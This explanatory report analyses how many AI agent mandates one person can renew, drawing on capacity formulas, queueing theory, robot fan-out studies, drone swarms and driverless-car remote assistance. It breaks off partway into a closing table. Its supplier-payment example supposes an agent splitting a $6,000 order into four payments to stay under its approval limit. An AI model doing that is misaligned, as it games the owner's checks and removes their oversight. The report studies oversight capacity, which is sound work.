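# Human attention limits when one principal must re-authorize many AI agents

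## What does it mean for one person to re-authorize many AI agents?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over hours or months and chooses its own steps. Its principal is the person or small team on whose authority it acts. The principal gives the agent a mandate for a stated period: a goal, some powers (such as access to accounts or the right to spend money) and limits on those powers. Re-authorization, or renewal, is the principal's decision to continue the mandate, change it or end it. Renewing one agent's mandate takes little effort. But a principal can start another agent in about a minute without gaining any more time for reviews, so the mandates that need a decision can easily outnumber those the principal has time to consider.

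Ordinary software needs much less re-authorization than AI agents do. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts agents with programs such as Kubernetes operators, which keep a cluster of servers in a prescribed state. A developer writes the operator's policy beforehand, so anyone who has read it knows roughly what the operator will do next year. An agent chooses its actions while it runs, based on its goal, memory and observations. A principal who gives an agent a mandate is therefore agreeing to behavior that nobody has listed yet. Foster argues that overseeing such systems becomes a problem of allocating attention, whereas overseeing conventional software mostly meant issuing commands.

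### Approving, watching and renewing

Suppose a small manufacturer gives an agent a three-month mandate to pay suppliers. The agent may pay any invoice under $2,000 that matches an order, but it may never change a supplier's bank details. In the second week, an invoice for $2,400 comes in, and the agent stops until the owner permits or refuses the payment. This is action approval, permission for a single step. The facts the owner needs mostly fit on one screen, and the owner can answer in seconds or minutes.

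The owner can also watch the agent work by following a log or dashboard, and step in when something looks wrong. Watching takes time in proportion to how long the agent runs, whether or not anything happens.

When the mandate expires after three months, the owner has to decide whether to renew it, which takes more thought than approving a payment or following a log. First, the owner has to check whether the goal is still right. If the firm moved half its purchasing to a new supplier in February, the agent may be faithfully doing a job the firm no longer needs. The owner also has to judge three months of payments together, because the pattern can be bad even when each payment looked fine. An agent that split a $6,000 order into four payments of $1,500 would have stayed under the limit every time and never asked the owner for approval. Finally, the owner has to decide what the agent may do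 next. Raising the limit to $5,000 would spare the owner many interruptions, but it would also raise the cost of each mistake, and the owner has to guess how the agent will behave with a power it has never had.

Researchers have mostly measured action approvals, so the claim that renewal is the most demanding of these tasks is based on what renewal involves rather than on timing data.

Some evidence suggests that the burden is moving toward renewal. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, completed around 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied usage data from Codex, OpenAI's agent. The share of users who had submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly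 tenfold over the first months of 2026. If agents stop less often and take on longer tasks, the principal sees less of the work as it happens and learns about more of it only when the mandate comes up for renewal. The decisions that people at OpenAI still make already look more like renewals than approvals. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

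### Scheduled and event-triggered review

Some reviews are scheduled, like the supplier agent's review every three months. Others follow an event, such as a supplier complaint, the agent hitting its spending limit twice in a day, or the vendor replacing the underlying model. A principal needs both kinds. Reviews that follow events can catch problems early, but a goal may become outdated without triggering a review, and then only a scheduled one will catch it.

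Both kinds of review draw on the same attention budget, meaning the hours per week that a reviewer can give to careful review. As an illustration, with numbers that nobody has measured, suppose a reviewer has 600 minutes a week. The reviewer spends the first 5 minutes of each review recalling the agent's purpose and the last decision, and finds no faults in that time. If twenty renewals fall due this week and each takes 20 minutes, they use 400 minutes. The remaining 200 minutes are enough for six half-hour event-triggered reviews, with 20 minutes left over.

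Next week another twenty renewals fall due, but ten events come in and take 300 minutes. That leaves 300 minutes for the renewals, or 15 each. Total time per review falls by a quarter, but useful time falls by a third, from 15 minutes to 10, because the reviewer finds nothing in the first 5 minutes. If the reviewer instead keeps spending 20 minutes on each renewal, five of the twenty mandates get no review. Either way the renewals lose time to the events, because events usually feel more urgent than a date on the calendar.

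A reviewer who opens an agent's file because of a complaint can go on to judge the whole mandate and so complete the next scheduled renewal early. In this example, that saves the 5 minutes of remembering a second time, but the reviewer still has to do the judging.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Some of the most detailed public figures on agent work and the human attention available for it come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) combined the company's employment records, logs of AI use, output counts for several jobs, staff surveys, Slack and calendar data, and hiring scorecards with 17 interviews. Their figures show how much attention agents take up in general, mostly in sessions that an employee starts and steers. They were studying jobs and hiring, and did not measure the renewal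 of mandates.

By August 2026, such interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organization alone, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean digest that explains how Wilmers and colleagues defined their measures. They counted the time of subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task), excluded waits of more than 30 minutes, and calculated staff hours as headcount times 40.

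A ratio of six to one comes to 240 agent hours per employee per week. Six agents working 40 hours each would produce that total, but so would about one and a half agents running nonstop, or 240 one-hour tasks, so the ratio can't be converted into a number of mandates. The true ratio is lower than six if Anthropic employees work more than 40 hours a week. But the count also leaves out swarms of agents that run entirely on their own, as a Chinese news account, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, points out. That omission matters more for renewal, because an agent that nobody is steering depends most heavily on the terms of its mandate.

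Agents also spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a *Fortune* article whose title is one employee's description of the job. Elapsed time includes time when the employee is at lunch or in a meeting, so the 80% very likely combines waits for a busy person with waits for someone who was away. Even if this figure excludes waits of more than 30 minutes, as the count of agent hours does, it would still include shorter absences.

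It is also unclear how much harm the waiting does. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. For oversight, an agent that waits for an answer is at least not acting without one. A company could also quickly lower the 80% by having its people answer without thinking.

The estimates of reading time are harder to dismiss. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an average employee would need to read all the text their agents produce in a week, assuming 0.75 words per token (the unit in which language models produce text) and a reading speed of 250 words per minute. Hochstein gives the results by department. The last column below adds a calculation for the illustrative reviewer, assuming they spend all of their 600 minutes a week reading.

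| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Share readable in 600 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 2.4% |

At the assumed reading speed, the output of about 6.4 million words would take 424 hours to read. A week has 168 hours, so even an engineer who never slept would get through only about 40% of it.

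These figures estimate reading time, and renewing an agent's authorization could take less time or more. No sensible reviewer would read every line of a log before deciding whether to renew, and a good summary might replace most of it. But 250 words per minute is a pace for easy prose. Code and contracts take longer to read, and even longer to judge. The department figures are averages, so a few very heavy users may account for a good part of the 424 hours.

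Unread work isn't necessarily bad. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote with code that the same people wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Park reports that they found no difference in how often someone later deleted or reverted it. This is real evidence that the agents' code was about as good as the staff's own, but weaker evidence that no faults went unnoticed, because people only revert the faults they notice, and the reading figures suggest that they weren't looking at most of the output.

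Anthropic's employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", which is work on the agents themselves rather than the task at hand. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22% in about a year, according to an automatic classifier that sorted a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Meta-work included writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing for other agents, and building dashboards. Hochstein notes that the share was 29% in the infrastructure group. The overall figure doesn't measure working time, since a session may take two minutes or a whole afternoon. Some press accounts reported it as if it did, including Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which says employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents.

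Hochstein's examples of meta-work include performance reviews of agents, the closest the study comes to covering renewal. The 22% figure combines these reviews with everything else, so it doesn't show how much time they take. He also mentions an agent that sorts other agents' requests, and one engineer's complaint explains why somebody wanted it. The engineer said that an agent raises a trivial request the way a small child raises an unopened juice box, "with the same level of concern" as a bleeding finger. An employee in that position has no easy way to tell which events deserve one of the week's half-hours.

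It is unclear how far these findings apply beyond Anthropic. The company builds the agents it studied, analyzed its own records, and has not released the raw data, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. It also tripled in size over the year, which makes before-and-after comparisons difficult. Outside researchers interviewed by the *Guardian*, whose article Bot Mutiny summarizes, questioned the motives and framing of the report, which appeared shortly before an expected stock market listing. Their criticism applies most strongly to the productivity claims. A company about to sell shares has less obvious reason to exaggerate how badly its staff keep up with its agents, although that claim also makes the agents look capable.

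Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) later drew on 66 interviews, conducted by the company's economists, about how AI is changing work at 58 companies. All of the companies use Claude, and interviews are poorly suited to producing a ratio that can be compared with six to one. OpenAI is a better comparison. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that ratio for the company's research organization. The figure counts running time in eight-hour units and doesn't measure results. It is about a sixth of Anthropic's figure for research. The two labs may work differently, but such a wide gap could also come from differences in definition, such as whether subagents count. It is safer to conclude that at both labs agents now work more hours than the researchers who direct them.

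### How many agents people run today

Most people who use agents manage far fewer than this. Johnston and colleagues found that a little more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point in a given week. The attention budget probably doesn't constrain the rest yet, although the agents running at any one time may be only some of those a person must re-authorize. Someone with twenty agents that each run for an hour on a different day has twenty mandates to renew, even though no two agents ever run at once.

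In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values OpenAI researchers' agent use at the prices outside customers pay. That figure doesn't count agents, since more expensive models and longer runs would also raise it. Still, if use doubles every month, it will be eight times as high at the end of a three-month mandate as at its start.

The largest swarm in present practice has about 10,000 agents. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof, found by an internal system, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. The result, announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the run used 10,000 agents over 88 hours. The management scholar Tom Davenport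 also puts the swarm at about 10,000.

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks that governments should outlaw swarms of this kind. In his view, a human can stay in the loop only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten," and beyond that nobody can keep track of what they are all doing. He gives no measurement to support this judgment. His limit also applies to watching agents, whereas a person who renews their mandates can take them one at a time, so the limit for renewal could be a good deal higher than ten.

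The Navier–Stokes run lasted less than four days, so a weekly renewal would never have fallen due, and only an event could have prompted a review. It is also unclear how many mandates the run involved. If all 10,000 agents shared one goal and one set of powers, their principal had a single decision to make, about an enormous record. If each agent had its own powers, there were 10,000 decisions, and the reviewer with 600 minutes a week would need more than six years to make them at 20 minutes each.

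## How many renewals fit into one person's time?

A rough ceiling follows from the hours of attention a reviewer has each week (A), the weeks between one renewal of a mandate and the next (T), and the hours each renewal takes (r). Between two renewals of the same mandate the reviewer has A × T hours to spend, and every agent uses up r of them. The largest number of agents is therefore

N = A × T / r

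A reviewer with 10 hours a week can keep up with 10 × 1 / 0.5 = 20 agents if every mandate needs weekly renewal and each renewal takes 30 minutes. With 1,000 agents on weekly renewal, the same reviewer has 36 seconds for each, enough to read about 150 words at 250 words per minute.

Renewing less often raises the ceiling. If each renewal still took half an hour, the same reviewer could handle 80 agents by renewing every four weeks, or 260 by renewing quarterly. But a quarter's work leaves a longer record than a week's, so r probably grows with T. Suppose a renewal takes 5 minutes of recollection plus 25 minutes for each week of work under review. A weekly renewal still takes 30 minutes, but a quarterly one takes five and a half hours, so the ceiling is 23 agents. No interval, however long, raises it above 24. Handling 260 agents with half-hour quarterly renewals would leave the reviewer a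 little over two minutes for each week of an agent's work.

Real renewals probably fall between these cases. Deciding whether the firm still needs the supplier agent takes about as long after a quarter as after a week, but checking its payments for a pattern takes longer after a quarter.

Principals may also set different intervals for different agents. The sum of r/T over all agents then has to stay within A. At 30 minutes per renewal, ten agents renewed weekly and forty renewed every four weeks exactly fill the 10 hours. Averaging the intervals first gives the wrong ceiling, because the mean of 3.4 weeks would allow 68 agents when the true number is 50.

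### Adding event-triggered reviews

Event-triggered reviews come out of the same 10 hours. If each agent causes λ events a week and each event takes e hours to review, the condition becomes

N × (r/T + λe) ≤ A

If every agent causes an event once a fortnight (λ = 0.5) and each event takes 15 minutes (e = 0.25), an agent on weekly renewal takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 hours of the principal's time a week. The ceiling then falls from 20 agents to 16.

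Events matter much more when renewals are rare. With half-hour renewals every quarter, they lower the maximum from 260 agents to 61. Even a principal who never renewed anything could handle only 80 agents, because the events alone would fill the week.

The event rate depends partly on what the principal asks to hear about. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes the oversight of agents as allocating a finite resource. Whenever a guard (software that decides which actions must wait for a person) escalates an action, it uses some of that person's attention. The paper is about approving actions, but the same reasoning applies to events that call for a review of the whole mandate. A principal who wants to know about every failed payment has chosen a high λ and will have time for fewer agents. A higher threshold for reporting events frees some hours, but the principal will miss some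 events that matter.

### Why a fully booked reviewer falls behind

Reviews would start to pile up if a principal took on sixteen agents, which would take up all 10 hours. Events come irregularly, and a reviewer can't use a quiet Tuesday to deal with a complaint that will arrive on Thursday. A fully booked week has no room to make up the idle time.

Queueing theory puts numbers on this. In the simplest model, reviews arrive at random, one reviewer handles them, and their lengths vary randomly (following an exponential distribution) around a mean of r. The load is the share of the reviewer's hours that incoming work takes up. The mean time from a review's arrival to its decision, including the review itself, is then r / (1 − load). For 30-minute reviews:

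| Load | Half-hour reviews per week | Mean time to a decision, in review hours | The same for a reviewer with 10 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1 | a tenth of a week |
| 80% | 16 | 2.5 | a quarter of a week |
| 90% | 18 | 5 | half a week |
| 95% | 19 | 10 | one week |

Going from sixteen reviews a week to nineteen adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the average wait for a decision four times as long. At twenty, the average wait never stabilizes and the backlog grows without limit.

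Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work with a more general version of this model. They have in mind people who check AI drafts such as code or legal files, so their tasks are single outputs, and they derive their results mathematically without observing any reviewers. The mean wait before a review begins is

load / (1 − load) × (1 + c²) / 2 × r

where c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The simple model is the case c² = 1. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, c² would be zero and the wait would halve, so that at 95% load a decision would take a little over 5 hours instead of 10. Reviews of a standard length help, then, but the wait still shoots up as the load approaches 100%.

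In their model, review times vary mostly because of rework, when a reviewer misses an error and the draft comes back later for a long repair. In their worked example, doing a task by hand takes an hour, with little variation. With AI help it takes 51 minutes on average, usually half an hour of checking, but 15% of the drafts come back and need a long repair. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives a mean wait of about 33 minutes for the manual tasks and 42 minutes for the AI-assisted ones. The saving in average time outweighs the added variation only when the team is much busier.

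Something similar should happen with mandates. A fault that a reviewer misses in March may return in April as a complaint that takes up an afternoon. The terms of the capacity condition therefore depend on each other, so a principal who halves r to fit in more agents may see λ and e rise a few weeks later.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a sensible reviewer also accepts more risk as the queue grows. Each minute spent on one draft delays every draft behind it, so the reviewer skips those that look safe enough. In one example, risky drafts become more common, and the reviewer raises the cutoff for skipping a draft from an 11% estimated chance of error to 33%. The modeled reviewer is never tired or careless, so fatigue, which has its own literature, would add to this effect.

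The queueing formula overestimates delays for scheduled renewals, because the principal knows their dates in advance. Twenty mandates that began on the same Monday will expire together, but the principal can stagger them. The formula fits events better, since nobody chooses when they arrive. A workable plan would put the renewals on a fixed timetable and leave enough time free for events.

How much time to leave free is uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people supervising several drones, cite earlier work in which operators performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That figure applies to continuous sessions, so it's only a rough guide for someone who reviews mandates for 10 hours spread over a week. If it did carry over, the reviewer could schedule only 7 of those hours,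 and the ceiling would drop from 16 agents to 11.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by level of risk. When the load exceeds it, the system should add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The recommendation is about approving actions, but the measures also apply to the capacity condition. More reviewers raise A, and pausing agents lowers N. Delay lowers λ if it makes the agents work more slowly. If requests merely wait longer in line, delay can smooth out a busy day but doesn't relieve a lasting overload.

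### When many agents raise the same event

So far each agent's events have been independent of the others', but often they won't be. If a vendor replaces the model that sixteen agents run on, all sixteen may need a review on the same morning.

Suppose one such shared event happens every two weeks and there are no other events. The average is still half an event per agent per week, so the capacity condition gives the same result as before. But the sixteen reviews arrive together and take 4 hours, on top of 8 hours of renewals, so the reviewer has only 10 hours for 12 hours of work that week. The following week has only 8 hours of work, so the reviewer can catch up, though some decisions will be late. Bartolucci and Vivo account for such bursts with a larger variability factor in the formula for waiting time. With 1,000 agents, a single shared event would create 250 hours of reviews, or 25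 weeks of the reviewer's available time.

A common cause can also save time. The principal might spend two hours studying the new model and apply the conclusions to every agent that uses it, as long as the agents depend on the model in similar ways. If the new model is worse at reading invoices, the supplier agent may need a different mandate, while an agent that drafts newsletters can keep its current one.

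It also matters what agents do while they wait for review. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for building legal and business constraints into agent software, models requests to human operators as a queue and compares the wait with how long an action can still be undone. The paper deals with single actions, but the same problem arises when a mandate is under review. If the supplier agent keeps paying invoices while its review waits behind fifteen others, the bank may have settled the payments before anyone looks.

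Somebody could also cause a burst on purpose. Turan simulates an attack that floods the reviewer with requests, but it hasn't been tried on people.

### What a longer review finds

The ceiling of 20 agents rests on renewals of 30 minutes, and nothing so far says why a renewal should take 30 minutes and not 10. That depends on how much more a reviewer finds in the extra time. For the running example, suppose an agent has a fault that a review could reveal. A review of t minutes finds it with probability

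0, if t is 5 or less

1 − exp(−(t − 5)/20), if t is more than 5

After the first 5 minutes, a reviewer who hasn't yet found the fault has about a 5% chance of finding it in each further minute. A 30-minute review has 25 useful minutes, so the chance of finding the fault is 1 − exp(−1.25), or 71%.

| Minutes per review | Agents that fit into 600 minutes | Chance of finding an existing fault |
|---|---|---|
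| 5 | 120 | 0% |
| 10 | 60 | 22% |
| 15 | 40 | 39% |
| 20 | 30 | 53% |
| 30 | 20 | 71% |
| 60 | 10 | 94% |

The 5 minutes are again the time the reviewer needs to recall the mandate. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes the same delay in people controlling several robots. It includes a "switching interval" in which the operator works out what a robot is doing, while the robot's performance may keep getting worse. Cummings and Mitchell would have liked to measure this delay separately, but their software recorded only when an operator turned to a drone, not when the operator understood the situation. There is good reason to include a delay, but 5 minutes is a guess. It may be too short for a mandate the reviewer last saw three months ago, and too long if someone has prepared a good summary.

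The rest of the curve is also illustrative. It resembles Bartolucci and Vivo's, where the chance of missing an error also falls exponentially with review time. Their curve has no unproductive start, but it allows for errors that no amount of review would catch. This is realistic because some faults leave no trace in the material a reviewer sees. If a fifth of faults left no trace, a 30-minute review would find 57% of faults instead of 71%.

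Two features of the curve matter for the rest of the argument, and neither depends much on the exact numbers. First, the opening minutes of a review are unproductive, so a reviewer who divides the week's 600 minutes among 120 agents, five minutes each, finds nothing. Second, returns diminish. The first half-hour on an agent gives a 71% chance of finding its fault, and a second half-hour adds 22 percentage points. The unproductive start favors fewer, longer reviews, and diminishing returns favor spreading the time across more agents, so the best length is somewhere in between.

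The curve also leaves out the reviewer's condition. It optimistically gives the twentieth review of the week the same chance of success as the first.

### Fan-out in robotics

Robotics researchers faced a version of this problem when they wanted one operator to run several robots. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once without loss of performance. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and on interaction time, which is how long the person needs to bring it back up:

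fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot needs 10 minutes of attention and then works alone for 30, the operator can attend to three others before returning to it. That makes four robots in all, where the "plus one" is the robot the operator started with.

The renewal formula is the fan-out equation in different terms. Counted in the reviewer's hours, an agent renewed weekly needs half an hour of review and runs unattended for the other 9.5 hours of the review week, so its fan-out is 9.5 / 0.5 + 1 = 20.

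Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* (2004) with simulated robots that searched mazes. They first measured how long each type of robot could run alone, but people usually stepped in much sooner, because they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot with a long task. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, the time a robot kept making progress after a command. In one contest, eight people ran eight races each for prize money. The most capable robots stayed active 3.3 times as long per command as the simplest ones, and people kept 3.5 times as many of them active, which is close to the proportion the equation predicts.

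In a later contest, people used a smaller screen and had to scroll to see the whole maze. The estimated effort per robot was 25% to 46% higher. Interaction time, like r, depends partly on the tools.

Cummings and Mitchell pointed out that the original equation has no place for waiting. A person can solve only one hard problem at a time, so a second drone in trouble has to wait for the first. A drone also waits when the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. They added this waiting time to the equation:

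fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Twelve people, most of them with piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. Once they turned to a drone, they took 82 seconds on average to deal with its problem. A drone waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, but 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that it needed help. Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was smallest with software that acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people tried each version, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the two waits is so large that unnoticed problems probably did cause more delay than the queue.

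In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found another reason why predictions come out too high. They argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long the person thinks it can. If a robot can work alone for five minutes and its operator comes back after two, the operator has given it attention that another robot could have used. If the operator comes back after eight, the robot has stood idle for three. Either mistake lowers the number of robots at work. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and people fall further below that limit as their estimates get worse. In their experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated what people achieved, and a model that separated the two times did better.

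*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) presents a computer game, modeled on an escape room, for studying such questions. The player sends robots one at a time to fetch keys and open locks before time runs out, and estimates how long each will work alone. The player can't follow the robots continuously and has only projected paths and countdown timers based on those estimates. Every second the program counts the active robots. This count is the measured fan-out, which researchers can compare with each model's prediction. A second version adds walls, traffic and longer sequences of tasks.

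The result has held up in further tests by the same group. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed it in a new setting with less predictable robots. Perkins's dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), covered three successive experiments and again found the older models too optimistic. Perkins also let people direct robots in groups, which allowed them to run more robots but see and control less of what each one did. A principal who renews fifty similar mandates with one decision would presumably face the same trade-off.

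Mau (2007) dissents in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, showing mathematically and in simulations that the largest team one person can manage is never smaller than fan-out, and is often larger when tasks vary in length. The order in which the person takes the tasks also matters. Mau and Perkins probably differ because Mau asked how many robots a well-scheduled operator could serve, while Perkins counted how many robots real people kept busy. Perkins's count is the safer guide for a principal deciding how many agents to take on.

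### How far the analogy holds

The finding about estimates applies directly to renewals. A principal who sets a renewal date three months away is estimating that the agent can go unexamined for that long. If the agent's goal goes out of date after six weeks, the estimate was seven weeks too long, and more hours of review in the thirteenth week won't recover that time.

But a robot in these experiments usually stops when it runs out of instructions, and the operator can see this. An agent with an outdated goal keeps working and may look as productive as ever. This is the longest of the waits Cummings and Mitchell describe, the one in which nobody has noticed the problem, and it could last until the next renewal.

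A drone that waits for instructions sits idle, which lowers fan-out, but an agent whose mandate stays in force while the principal works through a backlog keeps working. The delay doesn't reduce output, so a principal who watches only output has no reason to hurry. If the mandate lapses on its expiry date, the agent stops as the drone does, and the backlog becomes visible.

The robot researchers could also measure neglect time, because performance fell when the operator stayed away too long. The principal instead chooses T, and can make the calculated number of agents as large as they like by choosing a longer one. Whether that choice is sound depends on how quickly mandates go bad, and the robot experiments were too short to measure this, since they lasted minutes or hours.

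Finally, fan-out is a count of working robots. An operator who gets a robot moving again can see at once that the fix succeeded. But in the running example, a reviewer who renews a mandate after 30 minutes has a 29% chance of having missed a fault that was there, and the agent keeps working whether or not the reviewer missed one.

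## What ratios have people managed with robots, drones and driverless cars?

People have managed anywhere from less than one machine each to about a hundred. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo) cites search-and-rescue work that took two or three people per robot, and a drone study in which one person handled 12 to 16 drones. These figures are hard to compare because managing a machine can mean steering it, choosing its next target or answering an occasional question. All of these tasks are closer to approving actions, or to watching, than to renewing a mandate.

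### Small teams of drones and robots

Cummings and Mitchell gave every operator four drones and instead varied the number of unexpected events that forced a change of plan, with seven in one half-hour session and thirteen in the other. With thirteen, the drones generally waited longer, both because they were queued for the operator's attention and because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed help.

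The operators who struggled most had software that warned of busy periods and suggested postponing some targets. They spent so long improving the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble, and Cummings and Mitchell judged that they weren't effectively controlling even the four they had. Only three people used that software. Earlier simulations cited in the paper, including one by Cummings and Guerlain, had found that one person could control from 1 to 12 drones, with various levels of autonomy.

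Whetten and colleagues let people choose how many robots to use. Their 48 participants, all novices, searched a simulated neighborhood for explosives; 16 worked alone and 32 worked in pairs. Everyone had six robots to find bombs inside five buildings, and some also had eight robots that swept the ground outside for mines. People who worked alone with the six bomb robots kept an average of 3.5 of them active. Finding a bomb meant following a color gradient on the screen, and most people drove a robot by hand once the gradient appeared.

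### Sharing the robots between two people

People working in pairs each ran 2.2 bomb-searching robots, over a third fewer than someone working alone. A pair found about seven bombs in 20 minutes and a single person found five, so the second person added less than the first. Whetten and colleagues attribute this to "task saturation", the point at which more robots no longer improve the result. There were only five buildings to search, so extra robots had little to do.

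The search for mines showed another limit. A pair found about 30 and a single person found 28. Most of the mines lay near the entrances to buildings, and once people had cleared those, the rest were harder to find and mattered less. The paper calls this "task diffusion".

The second person did help in other ways. In the condition with mines, people in pairs answered 42% more of a simulated commander's questions and reported 27% less time pressure. Pairs also found more mines when one partner ran most of the mine sweepers. Nine of the sixteen pairs were married couples and the others were friends, so they may have coordinated more easily than colleagues would.

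These results suggested that people working in pairs had spare capacity, and Whetten and colleagues used a computer simulation to estimate how much it might improve performance. In their model, a robot's performance declines while nobody attends to it, and an operator with free time can return before performance reaches the minimum. Performance peaked when the operator left half of their capacity free. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one fully occupied operator with ten, even after a 20% penalty for the effort of communicating. The best share of free time depends on the model's assumptions, which leave out human error and any loss from switching between robots, and no study with human participants has confirmed it.

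Adding a second reviewer of mandates would probably lead to something like task diffusion. If two reviewers in the running example split the same 20 agents, each agent would get an hour instead of half an hour, but the reviewers would find only about a third more faults than one reviewer would. If they split 40 agents instead, they would find twice as many faults as one reviewer with 20, but still miss 29%.

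### A swarm of about a hundred

The highest ratio in a field trial comes from OFFSET, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. In November 2021, at an army training site built to look like a town, one commander directed a mixed swarm of small drones and ground robots. The vehicles searched for coded tags that stood for civilians, enemies and explosives. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and couldn't see the vehicles directly.

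Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. On the main test days, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that the commander directed in the same way. In one two-hour shift, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some simulated.

Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload, mostly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. It classified 377 of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, or about 3%. The share was 16% during 35 minutes on a day when important visitors came and the team tried to launch everything at once and keep it moving.

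Most of the commander's strain came from vehicles that didn't do what they were told, and the rest needed very little attention. The number of vehicles doesn't explain the worst moments. The longest overload lasted a little over four minutes, on a day when the radio network kept failing and the team had fallen back on 30 simulated vehicles. About half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. Simulated vehicles don't block each other's paths or lose their connection.

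The trial had only two commanders, both of whom had helped build the system. A crew in the field changed batteries and watched for danger. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated the visual part of the workload from a model of another task. The missions also changed from day to day. All of this makes it impossible to tell at what size the commanders' performance would have dropped.

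On the last day, both commanders shared the swarm, each taking one side of the town. The sensors recorded only one commander, who never reached overload. But the network failed repeatedly that afternoon too, and the commanders had little to command for part of it.

### Driverless cars

Companies that run driverless vehicles employ remote assistants, who help when a vehicle meets something it can't interpret. In a letter to the industry, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) complained that many manufacturers hadn't disclosed how many vehicles one assistant is responsible for. Seven companies replied, including Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, but only one reply contains enough numbers to work out a ratio.

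That company is Waymo, which had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The fleet count includes cars that were parked, charging or under repair, and Waymo withheld its exact operating ratios as confidential.

Waymo's other figures allow a rough correction. Its cars drove about 4 million miles a week, and 70 assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of attention a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles. Assuming a car in service averages 15 miles an hour, there were about 23 cars on the road for each assistant on duty.

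Staffing one seat around the clock also takes about four people who work 40 hours a week. Counting everyone Waymo would need to employ, the ratio is closer to ten cars per person. This matters to a principal who stops working at night while the agents continue.

The ratio is weaker evidence than Human Progress suggests in presenting it as hard data that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without help. An assistant who needs 30 seconds per request and is busy 70% of the time can answer 84 requests an hour. Spread over 340 miles, that would allow a request every four miles. The real rate may be far lower, but all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote on their replies.

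The February ratio may also be out of date. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas with Waymo service by September, up from six cities in February, and notes that the company does not disclose its exact fleet size. Waymo had told the senator that requests per mile were falling and that it would adjust staffing to match, so each assistant may now cover more cars.

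Legal limits are a poor guide to what a person can manage. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, a rule that Human Progress attributes partly to fears for taxi drivers' jobs. They have since loosened it. In the United States, the senator's report found no federal standards for remote assistance.

### What the high ratios depend on

The cases differ most in what the person has to decide.

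| Case | People | Machines per person | What the person decides | Where performance fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Mitchell | 12 | 4 simulated drones | Changes of route, use of weapons | With more surprises, especially with scheduling advice |
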